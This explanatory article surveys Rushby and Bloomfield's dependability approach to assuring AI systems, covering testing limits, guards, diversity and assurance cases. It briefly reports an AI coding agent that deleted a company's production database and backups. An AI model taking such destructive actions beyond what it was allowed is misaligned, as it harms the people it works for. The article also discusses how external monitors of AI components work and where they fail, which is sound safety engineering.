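# John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield on assuring AI systems from a dependability perspective

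## What does high assurance require, and why does machine learning fall short?

John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield are computer scientists who work on safety-critical systems such as aircraft flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems. Rushby works at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. Bloomfield is at City St George's, University of London, and has long been associated with the safety consultancy Adelard. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, they apply the practice of those industries to systems that contain machine learning. They published the report in July 2024 and revised it in August 2024 and June 2025. In a shorter companion, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (December 2024), they call themselves outsiders, "neither AI researchers nor developers", though each had written about assuring AI software as early as 1988.

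To assure a system is to justify the claim that it will never cause a given harm, or will cause it no more often than a stated rate, such as once in a million demands (occasions on which the system has to act). Making an AI system more reliable is welcome, but the system is not assured until someone can defend a bound on how often it fails. Dependability covers safety, security, reliability and related properties, and a hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm.

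Engineers in this field distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect, such as a wrong sign in a program. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault causes, such as a false altitude in the computer's memory. A failure is the resulting departure from required behaviour, as when the aircraft descends instead of flying level. Engineers can intervene at each stage. With fault avoidance, they try to build a system that has no faults. With fault tolerance, they catch the error and correct it before it causes a failure. Failure management and resilience cover what happens after a failure. For example, a failed train stops and goes out of service, or the railway revises its signalling after a crash.

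Aviation relies mainly on fault avoidance. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is currently infeasible for machine learning, so they turn to fault tolerance. Under what they call the dependability perspective, engineers place little or no reliance on the AI components behaving well and rely on the surrounding system instead. Engineers learned to use bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical systems in a similar way. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with the trustworthiness perspective, whose adherents claim assurance for the AI components themselves, based on training, analysis and testing. Real projects fall somewhere between the two.

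### The traditional process

In the December 2024 paper Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the engineering of a critical system to eight steps. An autopilot serves as the example.

1. **Environment.** Engineers describe the world the system will work in: the airframe, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, the pilots.
2. **System requirements.** They state what effect the system should have on that world, such as holding a set altitude within some range. How it does so comes later.
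3. **Hazard analysis.** They look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as an uncommanded pitch down.
4. **Safety requirements.** They set constraints and tolerable failure rates, and may add that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.
5. **Requirements validation.** They check that the safety requirements eliminate or mitigate every hazard. A remedy can bring hazards of its own (a fire suppression system can fail too), so the work loops until it settles.
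6. **Specification.** They describe how the system will work.
7. **Implementation and verification.** They build it and show that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements.
8. **Assurance case.** They assemble the whole into a structured argument from evidence to the claim that the system is safe enough to deploy.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because verification failed, even though the industry's methods are elementary: code review, static analysis (examining code without running it) and testing, with very little mathematical proof. Investigators have traced the failures that did occur to requirements validation and the steps that feed it, which suggests that the difficulty lies there. The verification methods are also slow and expensive, and assurance for the most critical avionics typically costs more than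 development.

Rushby and Bloomfield's standard example is the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. On his pages at SRI, Rushby explains that the aircraft's MCAS function pushes the nose down, and that Boeing first designed it to act only when both the wing's angle to the airflow and the g-force passed a limit. Boeing later dropped the g-force condition, so one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS in routine flight. As far as Rushby knew, the software met its requirements.

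Machine learning undermines the specification and verification steps of this process because engineers do not know in detail how a trained component works. A foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others build applications, also undermines every step from the environment to requirements validation, because its developer does not know where people will use it.

### Why testing alone cannot do the job

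Testing cannot replace analysis for a passenger aircraft because it would take too long. Regulators require a catastrophic failure condition to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole life of all aircraft of a type. Together, those aircraft make about 10^8 to 10^9 flights of some 90 minutes each, so the tolerable rate is about one failure in 10^9 hours. That is around 115,000 years, so even testing a thousand copies at once would take more than a century.

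Even that would provide very little assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby use a rule of thumb from Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993): after n hours without failure, and with no other information, the odds of another n hours without failure are about 50–50.

The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose the system fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so that its chance of running n hours without failure is e^(−λn). An assessor who knows nothing about λ gives every value equal weight beforehand, which statisticians call a flat prior. After n clean hours, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each λ by e^(−λn). The chance of m more clean hours is then

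∫e^(−λ(n+m))dλ ÷ ∫e^(−λn)dλ = n/(n+m),

where both integrals run from zero to infinity. Setting m = n gives one half. Setting m = 10n gives 1/11, or about 9%. A flat prior is only one convention for ignorance. Weighting each rate by 1/√λ, another common choice, raises the one half to about 71%. No such choice brings the testing time down from millennia to months.

The tests must also meet strict conditions. Testers have to draw cases at random from an accurate model of operational use and judge pass or fail correctly, and the future has to resemble the past. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on the 1993 paper and conceded that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, though it can still be doubted whether the simulator is accurate and scores the results correctly. They also corrected readers who thought they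 had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, when the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

That correction matters for AI because much of it needs far less assurance than aviation does. Bloomfield and Rushby call assurance weak at about 10^−3, modest at 10^−6 and strong at 10^−9, and suggest 10^−12 for risks to humanity's existence. They admit that these allocations are speculative. Toward the weaker end, they accept that statistically valid testing might suffice for an AI system with a specific job, but they do not consider typical AI benchmarks statistically valid.

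### What prior confidence adds

Aircraft fly safely, so something besides testing must account for their safety. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed a theory of what this is. The civil aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical level the paper lists. Reviewers working through these objectives do not expect to find faults at that stage, and they do not measure failure rates. On this theory, the extra work raises the probability p that the software has no relevant faults. Software without such faults never fails, however long it runs, so the probability that the software will survive any period of use without failure is at least p.

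Certifiers also want protection in case the software does have faults, and here testing comes back in. The difficulty is that nobody knows how often a faulty version would fail. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, found a way round it: assume whichever failure rate makes the prediction worst. This is Conservative Bayesian Inference, or CBI. Let x be the chance that a faulty version would have got through n hours of testing without failing. After n clean hours, the chance of a further 10n clean hours is at least the minimum, over all x between 0 and 1, of

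(p + (1−p)x^11) / (p + (1−p)x).

The minimum falls at an intermediate value of x because tests would almost certainly have exposed a very unreliable version, and a nearly perfect one would do little harm later. For p = 0.95, the worst defect has roughly a one-in-five chance of showing up in the tests and a nine-in-ten chance of showing up in the following period, which is ten times as long.

The illustrative figures below are calculated from the formula and its counterpart for a further n hours, and are not the authors' own.

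| Prior confidence p in no faults | Worst-case chance of another n clean hours | Worst-case chance of another 10n clean hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

This is the basis for Bloomfield and Rushby's statement that someone with 95% prior confidence who sees n failure-free hours can expect another 10n. The right-hand column also shows that nearly all of the assurance comes from p. With p = 0.95 and no testing, the worst-case chance of surviving a very long period is already 0.95, and the tests raise it only to 0.96.

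Even a tenfold multiplier leaves testing far short of 10^9 hours, so Bloomfield and Rushby close the gap with what they call bootstrapping. Few aircraft of a new type are in service in the first year, so certifiers might need confidence in only 10^5 hours of operation, which requires 10^4 hours of testing. A first year without failures then supports a larger fleet in the second year, and so on. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to bootstrapping based only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with him that early passengers bear a higher estimated risk than later ones, but consider this ethical provided the initial risk is already tolerable.

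Nobody has directly measured p, the prior that machine learning is supposed to lack, even for aircraft software. In 2014 Rushby and colleagues were still proposing to estimate it, partly by asking certifiers how many of a hundred approved systems they would expect ever to fail. Strigini and Povyakalo noted that the records of past products cannot settle its value either, because a long clean record does not prove that a product had no faults. In conventional software, p is therefore an expert judgement that fits a very good safety record. This weakens the theory as an exact account of certification, but the safety record still needs explaining, and testing cannot explain it.

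### Why a trained component lacks the prior

The case against machine learning rests on the top row of the table, where p = 0 and testing without failures guarantees nothing in the worst case.

Bloomfield and Rushby give several reasons why p is hard to raise for a trained component. Its behaviour comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs on the examples look right. The hope is that it will then behave correctly on similar cases, and no strong method guarantees that it will. A reviewer who opens up the finished network finds weights, and cannot read off from them why it does what it does. There is usually no specification either. Engineers can write down what "hold altitude" means, but they have no comparable definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, and without one a verifier has nothing to check the network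 against. (Assuring perception is a large problem in its own right.)

Nobody expects an image classifier to be free of faults, so for such a component p is zero almost by definition. The argument can, however, be made with a weaker standard. Strigini and Povyakalo extended it to "quasi-fault-freeness", where the assessor is confident only that the failure probability is very close to zero. Bloomfield's colleagues at City St George's have since applied CBI to self-driving cars. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) start from an assessor's prior confidence that a classifier meets its engineering target, which need not be perfection. The inference therefore works for learned components, but it requires a reason, independent of the test results, to believe that the target has been met, and the opacity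 of these components removes that reason.

Two lines of research might supply such a reason. The first is formal verification of neural networks, in which a program proves that a property holds for every input in some range. Researchers have mostly pursued robustness, which means that a small change in the input does not flip the output. As of June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby judged that guaranteed methods had scaled only to relatively simple systems, well short of a self-driving car's object detector. They also object that a robust network can be consistently wrong, so a proof of robustness does not establish the accurate perception a car needs. Faster tools would ease the first problem but not the second. They compare most proofs about neural networks to static analysis, which can rule out certain coding faults without showing that a program works as intended.

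The second line is interpretability, in which researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network represent. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge progress in tying learned concepts to particular clusters of artificial neurons, but say in a footnote that this is "still some way from the understanding required for assurance". They don't say how much understanding would be enough. Their own process implies that a reviewer would have to show from the network's internals that a safety property holds in all the circumstances the system may meet. Finding the neurons that respond to bicycles falls far short of showing that the system will notice every bicycle. Partial understanding could still justify a modest p, and by the table even p = 0.5 would help a good deal, but Bloomfield and Rushby do not explore this possibility for interpretability.

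### Fat tails

Developers who try to do without the prior by finding and fixing failures until few remain may stop making progress. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with an example from Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million demands. Another has 100,000, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion demands. Both systems fail about once in a million demands, so they can't be distinguished by their overall failure rates.

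If each system handles a billion demands, it will fail about a thousand times. In the first system, every fault will have caused about ten failures, so engineers will have seen them all and can repair them. In the second, nearly every failure will come from a different fault, so engineers will have seen roughly a thousand faults, only 1% of the total. Repairing all of those lowers the failure rate by 1%. Statisticians say that such a distribution has a fat tail, meaning that very many rare causes together account for most of the harm.

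Road accidents seem to follow this fat-tailed pattern. On his SRI pages, Rushby mentions hearing of a set of scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while the other half needed 5,287. Those figures are hearsay, and Koopman invented his numbers as an illustration. Rushby and Bloomfield still use fat tails to forecast that minor failures of large language models may become rarer as the models improve, but that there is little reason to expect serious ones to decline significantly. Koopman's example does not support that forecast well. It assumes that engineers remove faults one at a time, whereas retraining on better data can remove thousands of related faults at once, or add new ones. A developer could begin to measure how often each happens by counting how many of a system's failures are repeats.

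### Road mileage as a test of the argument

Self-driving taxis are the hardest case for the argument against testing, because a fleet gathers experience far faster than any aircraft test programme. Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target of one death per billion miles, which they put at around 10^−7 per hour (at their assumed 30 mph it is closer to 3 × 10^−8). They doubt that the public would accept it. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, thought that a tenfold improvement on human drivers was "nowhere near good enough", and Bloomfield and Rushby find a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than humans plausible, which would make cars at least as safe as airliners.

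Under the same flat prior as before, 95% confidence that the death rate is below one per N miles requires about 3N miles without a death. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day at 30 mph, would need 100 days to cover the 300 million miles required to show that it matches human drivers. Showing a rate below one death per billion miles would take three billion miles, or a little under three years, and showing a hundredfold improvement on humans would take 30 billion miles, or about 27 years. The claim that testing alone is hopeless therefore holds for the strictest targets but not for the looser ones, at least once a large fleet is on the road. By then, however, the public is already exposed to the risk, so the calculation can support a decision to deploy only after it has been made.

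It also assumes that the miles are alike and the cars unchanged, and recent work on CBI shows that reliability claims can depend heavily on such assumptions. Failures may cluster, for instance. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. Moving to a new city also changes the conditions. In a worked example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a car has already completed 200 scenarios without failure in its new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises conservative confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, but adding more would not raise it further, because the assessor's prior assumptions limit how much the old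 evidence can contribute.

The level of detail in a fleet's records also matters. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that may brake unnecessarily or allow a dangerous manoeuvre. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor might try to be careful by assuming the worst about the missing detail. They show that even this approach can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Records that give only total miles driven and the number of crashes are less detailed than such a log.

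## How would guards, diversity and defence in depth protect a system whose AI is not trusted?

A guard is a component that checks another component during operation and intervenes when a check fails. Engineers call this runtime verification. It means checking a safety property in the situations that arise, instead of proving beforehand that it holds in all of them. A guard only has to recognise danger, which is often much easier than doing the AI's job. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, points out that if conventional software could work out the correct output every time, engineers would use it instead of the AI.

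A simple guard can add a lot of assurance, as Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, a set of slides from 2018, explains using a theory he developed with Littlewood. Let f be the chance that the AI does something unsafe on a given demand, and let p again be the probability that a component has no relevant faults, this time the guard. A guard without faults catches every unsafe action. If the guard does have faults, assume the worst, which is that it misses every unsafe action. The chance of an unsafe outcome is then at most

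f × (1 − p).

If f is one in 10,000 and p is 0.99, the bound is one in a million. Testing can establish an f of that size, and conventional engineering can support a high p for a small program with a clear specification. The two components don't have to fail independently, because the calculation already assumes that a faulty guard fails whenever the other component does. It does require the assessor's doubts about f and p to be unrelated, and a safe action to be available when the guard intervenes. The guard must also detect what is happening around it, which is the hard part for many AI systems.

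### What the guard has to see

Bloomfield and Rushby divide an autonomous system into perception and action. Perception turns sensor readings into a local model of what is currently around the system. Action uses the local model and a domain model, which describes how such things behave, to select what the system does next. Together the two models make up the system's world model.

A drone that must stay inside a fixed area can have a guard that reads its position from a satellite receiver, compares it with a stored boundary, and forces a landing if the drone gets too close. The guard needs no machine learning, so engineers can assure it by traditional means, however complicated the drone's AI is. Sometimes they can do without a guard by limiting what the AI is able to do. Adelard gives the example of a valve that physically cannot open beyond a certain flow rate. If every possible output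 is safe, the AI's choice of output doesn't affect safety. Adelard adds that the same would be true of a random number generator, so the developer still has to show that the AI is worth having.

A self-driving car's guard has to know where the other cars and the pedestrians are, and software normally needs machine learning to find them in camera images. The first design in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) therefore guards only the action system. The guard simulates each proposed manoeuvre in the car's existing model of its surroundings and rejects any that would cause a collision. Engineers can assure this calculation to a high level, but if the model leaves out a pedestrian, the guard will approve a manoeuvre that would hit that person.

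### How perception failed in Tempe

An accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how this can happen. An Uber test car driving itself at night killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the timeline from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation. The main steps were as follows (lidar measures distance with laser pulses).

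| Seconds before impact | What the car's software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the software classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected her, and the software classed her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | Changed the class to vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Changed the class to bicycle |
| 1.5 | Changed the class back to unknown, and planned to steer around her |
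| 1.2 | Changed the class to bicycle, found her in the car's path, and began a one-second delay before acting |
| 0.2 | Began to slow down and sounded an alert |

The sensors worked, but the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's classification. It therefore kept treating the woman as a new object with no record of movement, and did not detect that she was crossing the road. Combining several sensors, known as sensor fusion, did not help because the fused model had the same gap. A guard that relied on this model would have detected no problem until the last second or two.

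Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. In his 2018 slides, Rushby wrote that monitors checking the rules of safe driving "would surely have prevented" this crash and two fatal Tesla crashes. That claim is too strong for monitors in general, but plausible for a monitor that interprets the sensor readings in its own way. Rushby tentatively proposed such a monitor, though he thought it might share the main system's sensors.

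### Guards with their own view of the road

One remedy is to give the guard a second machine-learning perception system that is built differently, perhaps with other sensors, other training data or a simpler kind of model. This may well catch many of the first system's errors, but the guard now contains a component for which p is close to zero, so the bound above gives almost no protection. The argument has to rest on diversity, the hope that the two systems will not make the same mistake at the same time.

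Another remedy is to make the guard simple enough to work without machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby use automatic emergency braking as their model. A radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a short calculation based on the car's dynamics determines when to brake, whether the obstacle is a person or a bicycle. Engineers can assure such a guard strongly, but only for a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. It does nothing about a car approaching from the side. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a set of conditions a micro-ODD, after the "operational design domain", the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to work.

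The radar guard is also crude. Suppose a cardboard box is lying in the road. The main system recognises it as a box and prepares to drive over it, but the guard detects only an obstacle and brakes hard, perhaps causing a rear-end collision. To avoid this, Bloomfield and Rushby put a safety system between the two. It uses machine learning to build a simpler model in which the box is an unidentified and possibly dangerous object, and it has the car change lanes early so that the emergency brake doesn't have to act.

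This arrangement is defence in depth, and nuclear plants already use a similar one. A control system keeps the reactor at its normal operating point. If conditions drift too far, a limitation system makes a moderate correction, such as reducing power. If that isn't enough, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers define and enforce an envelope of safe pressures, temperatures, flows and neutron flux. The protection systems therefore do not need a detailed picture of the core.

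The layers need different levels of assurance. The emergency brake has to ensure safety within its micro-ODD, so it needs strong assurance. The safety system in the middle only has to make emergencies rarer, so weaker evidence is enough. However, the remaining emergencies are the ones the middle layer could not resolve, and they may be harder than average, so engineers need to know how the brake performs in those cases.

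One emergency guard covers only one micro-ODD, so the next step is to use several, for example one for highways and another for city traffic. If all of them run at once, their false alarms add up. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a selector that switches guards on and off according to the conditions, which will probably need machine learning. They think its task is simple enough for the trustworthiness perspective to provide adequate assurance. This concession matters because a selector that mistakes a city street for a highway could switch off the guard that the car needs.

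The most ambitious design is meant to make the main perception system itself assurable. Conventional perception works from effects to causes, inferring from an image which objects produced it. Predictive processing, a theory of how human perception works, reverses this. The system uses its current world model to predict the next sensor readings, compares the prediction with the actual readings, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Bloomfield and Rushby compare it to a Kalman filter (a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements) extended to complex data. While errors are small, a fast process keeps the model up to date. A large error counts as a surprise and triggers a slower process, which reassesses the situation or tries a different model.

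Predictive processing would address the fault in the Uber software fairly directly, because the system would keep an object's history and use it to interpret new readings, even if the object's label was uncertain. The system would also continuously measure how well its model matches the sensor readings. But a good match does not guarantee a correct model, because a wrong model can predict the next few readings well, and a sensor that misses an object produces no error to detect. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defence in depth with diverse, assured guards for the near term, and offer predictive processing as a possible longer-term route to assured models.

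### What guards cost

A guard can cause harm by acting when it shouldn't. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 cars drives ten hours a day, and each car's guard brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours. The fleet will brake needlessly 100 times a day. If real emergencies occur once in 100,000 hours, there will be 100 false alarms for every real emergency. A developer can make the guard less sensitive, but it will then miss more real emergencies. Uber's one-second delay was a compromise of this kind, and it used up most of the time that remained before the crash.

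The standard safe action can also be unsafe. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise self-driving taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the accident as a side collision and pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but here the software had to detect that a person was under the car. A guard that orders such a manoeuvre relies on perception, as the main system does.

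Layers also interact, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers generally have to develop them all together so that disagreements between them do not keep stopping the vehicle. This tends to reduce diversity, because teams that coordinate closely are more likely to share assumptions.

### How much does diversity buy?

If two channels each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, a system that fails only when both do will fail once in 100 million demands (10^−4 × 10^−4 = 10^−8). High assurance would then take very little effort, since ordinary testing can establish a rate of one in 10,000.

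Some situations are hard for both channels, so the channels tend to fail together. In an example with invented numbers, each channel fails once in 10,000 demands overall. One demand in 100,000 is hard, perhaps a pedestrian in dark clothes against low sun, and each channel fails on 90% of the hard demands. The chance that both channels fail on a hard demand is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so hard demands alone cause joint failures at a rate of 0.81 × 10^−5, or about eight in a million demands. That is some 800 times the rate predicted by independence. The second channel makes the system about 12 times safer, whereas it would make it 10,000 times safer if the channels failed independently.

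The general formula is short. Let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that the first and second channels fail on a demand x. Averaged over all demands, the chance that both fail is

average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b.

The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both channels. It can be negative if each channel is strong where the other is weak, and the system is then more reliable than it would be if the channels failed independently. Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that negative covariance is possible for software built by deliberately different methods. A radar and a camera might achieve it with respect to darkness, which affects only the camera.

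To rely on this, an assessor would need to know the covariance. Measuring it well enough to support a claim of 10^−8 means observing joint failures at about that rate, which is subject to the same limits on testing as before. Bloomfield and Rushby concede in a footnote that, although they have little doubt that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, it is difficult to demonstrate a benefit in any particular case or to estimate its size. Their stronger claims therefore rest on the simple assured guard, and they use diversity mainly to reduce how often that guard has to act.

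Language models call for particular caution because their developers train them on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For four-option questions, choosing at random among the wrong answers would produce a match about a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure covers only cases in which both models were wrong, so it cannot be put into the formula above, but it matters for a system that treats agreement between two models as a sign that both are right.

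### Guarding language models

The scheme is harder to apply to a language model because the guard often has neither a definite hazard nor an explicit world model to work with. Developers commonly rely on internal guardrails. They train the model further to refuse harmful requests or follow written principles, or they put rules in its instructions. Bloomfield and Rushby liken this to "the fox guarding the henhouse", since the suspect component is also applying the safeguard. In 2024 they wrote that external checks could provide limited assurance for language models. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) goes further, arguing that systems built around such a model cannot be assured at all without some form of external checking, because training leaves huge numbers of individually rare defects.

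In *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, Robert Stroud of Adelard (2026) quotes a company founder's account of an AI coding agent that deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups with a single command in April 2026. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Stroud also quotes a security firm's analysis, which concluded that it is useless to have an agent confirm its own irreversible actions, because the same system has just decided that they are a good idea. The founder and the firm are not neutral observers, but the engineering point does not depend on their account. Like the drone's boundary, a conventional permission check that blocked deletion of backups would have needed no understanding of the agent.

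A guard can do more when conventional software can check the AI system's output. If the system writes a railway timetable, for instance, a short program can confirm that no two trains occupy the same section of track at once. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a loop for generated programs and designs in which a verifier tests the output and, if it finds a counterexample, sends the counterexample back to the language model with an instruction to try again. The model can fail many times without harm because no output leaves the loop until it passes the verifier's tests.

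Mathematics offers an extreme case. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and was too long for anyone to read with care. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). People could accept the proof without reading it all or trusting Claude's reasoning, as long as they trusted the checking software and the axioms that the proof uses.

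Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement at its head, but mathematicians still have to confirm that this statement and its definitions express the Riemann hypothesis. That is manageable for a famous conjecture, but the equivalent step for a program that controls an aircraft is requirements validation, which is where things went wrong with the 737 MAX. A verifier could prove that AI-written flight software meets its specification, and the aircraft could still crash because the specification was wrong.

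Much of the work people give to language models has no formal criterion for success. For a legal summary or a piece of customer correspondence, Bloomfield and Rushby say the test is often "I know it when I see it", and they expect the checker will usually involve more AI. They want such checkers to be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than what they check. Some checks need only the same model. For example, to look for racial bias in a hiring tool, a developer can submit an application several times, changing only the applicant's race, and compare the decisions. For agents, Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, proposes an outside layer that watches an agent's inputs and outputs, converts them into formal events, and keeps a running estimate of the probability of failure. This estimate could warn an operator that the agent is going wrong, but it is not a justified bound on rare failures.

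An engineer in telecommunications interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) argued that if AI generates both a program and its guardrails, each should come from a different, independent AI system, just as the people who test software should not be the people who wrote it. Given the evidence on correlated errors, buying the two systems from different companies would not be enough to make them independent.

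Adelard expects that when a monitor detects a problem, control will usually pass to a human, because a conventional system can seldom take over the AI's task. People are poor at this job for well-known reasons. After a long run of good results they trust the system too much (automation bias), and after many false alarms they start to ignore the real ones. The Uber car had a safety driver, who took the wheel two hundredths of a second before impact. A reviewer who reads an AI system's answer before judging the case is also not an independent channel, because the answer influences the judgement. A developer could reduce this problem by having the reviewer reach a view first, but that would use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

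## How would an Assurance 2.0 case be built for a system that contains AI?

A developer who has surrounded an AI component with guards still has to write an assurance case, the last of the eight steps described earlier. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed stricter rules for writing one. They expected these rules to make the work easier and more reliable, since authors would have fewer choices to make and reviewers would know where to look for mistakes.

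An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the brake stops the car in time". Evidence is a record of an observation or measurement, such as a test report. The argument is a series of steps, each explaining why a claim follows from the claims or evidence beneath it.

In many existing cases the steps are inductive, meaning that the lower claims make the upper one likely but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". In a deductive step, the upper claim must be true if the lower ones are. Suppose an engineer argues that a car is safe because she has dealt with fire, brake failure and steering failure. There may be a fourth hazard, so the step is inductive. She can make it deductive by adding a side-claim that these are the only hazards,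 which she must then support, perhaps with the records of a careful hazard analysis. The side-claim gives a reviewer a definite statement to challenge, though it doesn't make the car safer.

Assurance 2.0 originally allowed five kinds of step. (Bloomfield and Rushby have since added a sixth, for arguing by refuting the opposite of a claim.)

| Step | What the author does | Example for a car's emergency brake |
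|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "The brake is reliable" becomes "the brake fails on at most one demand in 10,000" |
| Substitution | Supports a claim about one thing with a claim about another | Supports a claim about the program with a claim about its design, and a side-claim that the program follows the design |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Treats dry, wet and icy roads separately |
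| Calculation | Works out one quantity from others | Derives stopping distance from speed, reaction time and deceleration |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | Cites a test report for "the brake passed every track test" |

Much of this reasoning recurs across projects, so Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to write it up separately as "theories", such as an account of what a given kind of testing can establish. Experts could review a theory once, and engineers could then reuse it by showing only that it applies to their system.

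The finished case must also be indefeasible. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses this term to mean that people have searched for objections so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision. Some doubts may stay, provided people have identified them and judged them too small to matter.

### Weighing the evidence

Assurance case authors get from evidence to a useful claim in two steps. They first state what was measured, for example that test cars drove 30,000 hours on highways without the emergency brake having to act. From that they might infer the useful claim that the brake will have to act at most once in 10,000 hours. The second step requires a theory of statistical testing, and side-claims that the driving was typical and that the logs recorded every activation.

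Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger of skipping this step with a story from the Second World War. Bombers returning from missions had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed a reason to armour the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the figures covered only aircraft that had survived. Bombers hit in the engines had tended not to return, so the engines needed the armour.

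An assessor also has to ask how much the evidence adds to what people already believed. Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures for this, including one due to the economist John Maynard Keynes:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) ÷ P(C)].

Here P(C) is the assessor's belief in the claim C before seeing the evidence E, and P(C | E) is the belief afterward. If evidence moves an expert from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9), the measure is log₁₀(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.26. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "rather lukewarm", but the number is hard to interpret on its own, because the measure cannot exceed about 0.30 for an expert who starts at 0.5, even if the evidence makes them certain.

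They suggest checking such a result against other measures. One, which I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking, compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose the brake has to act either once in 10,000 hours, as claimed, or once in 1,000. A run of 100 hours without an activation has a 99% chance in the first case and a 90% chance in the second, so it barely distinguishes them. For 5,000 hours the chances are 61% and 0.7%, a ratio of about 90. Further evidence helps most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. After many successful tests, another success is expected, so the developer would do better to try something different, such as static analysis.

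For AI, the step from a measured claim to a useful one is often missing. A team may report that its testers tried for two weeks to get a model to write working malware and failed. The useful claim is that users will fail too, but Bloomfield and Rushby find that AI evaluation lacks theories that would justify inferring this from the test result.

### A car with an assured brake and an AI safety layer

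Bloomfield and Rushby hold that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works. Nobody understands an AI component that well, so an assurance case can use the AI to support only a modest claim. An example is the car described earlier, which has a radar-based emergency brake and an AI safety layer that makes emergencies rarer. The claims and figures below are invented.

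The top claim is that, on highways below 80 mph, the car has a serious forward collision at most once in 100 million hours. A calculation step derives it from two subclaims:

- **Brake:** the brake fails on at most one in 10,000 of the demands it receives.
- **AI layer:** with the layer running, the brake receives at most one demand in 10,000 hours.

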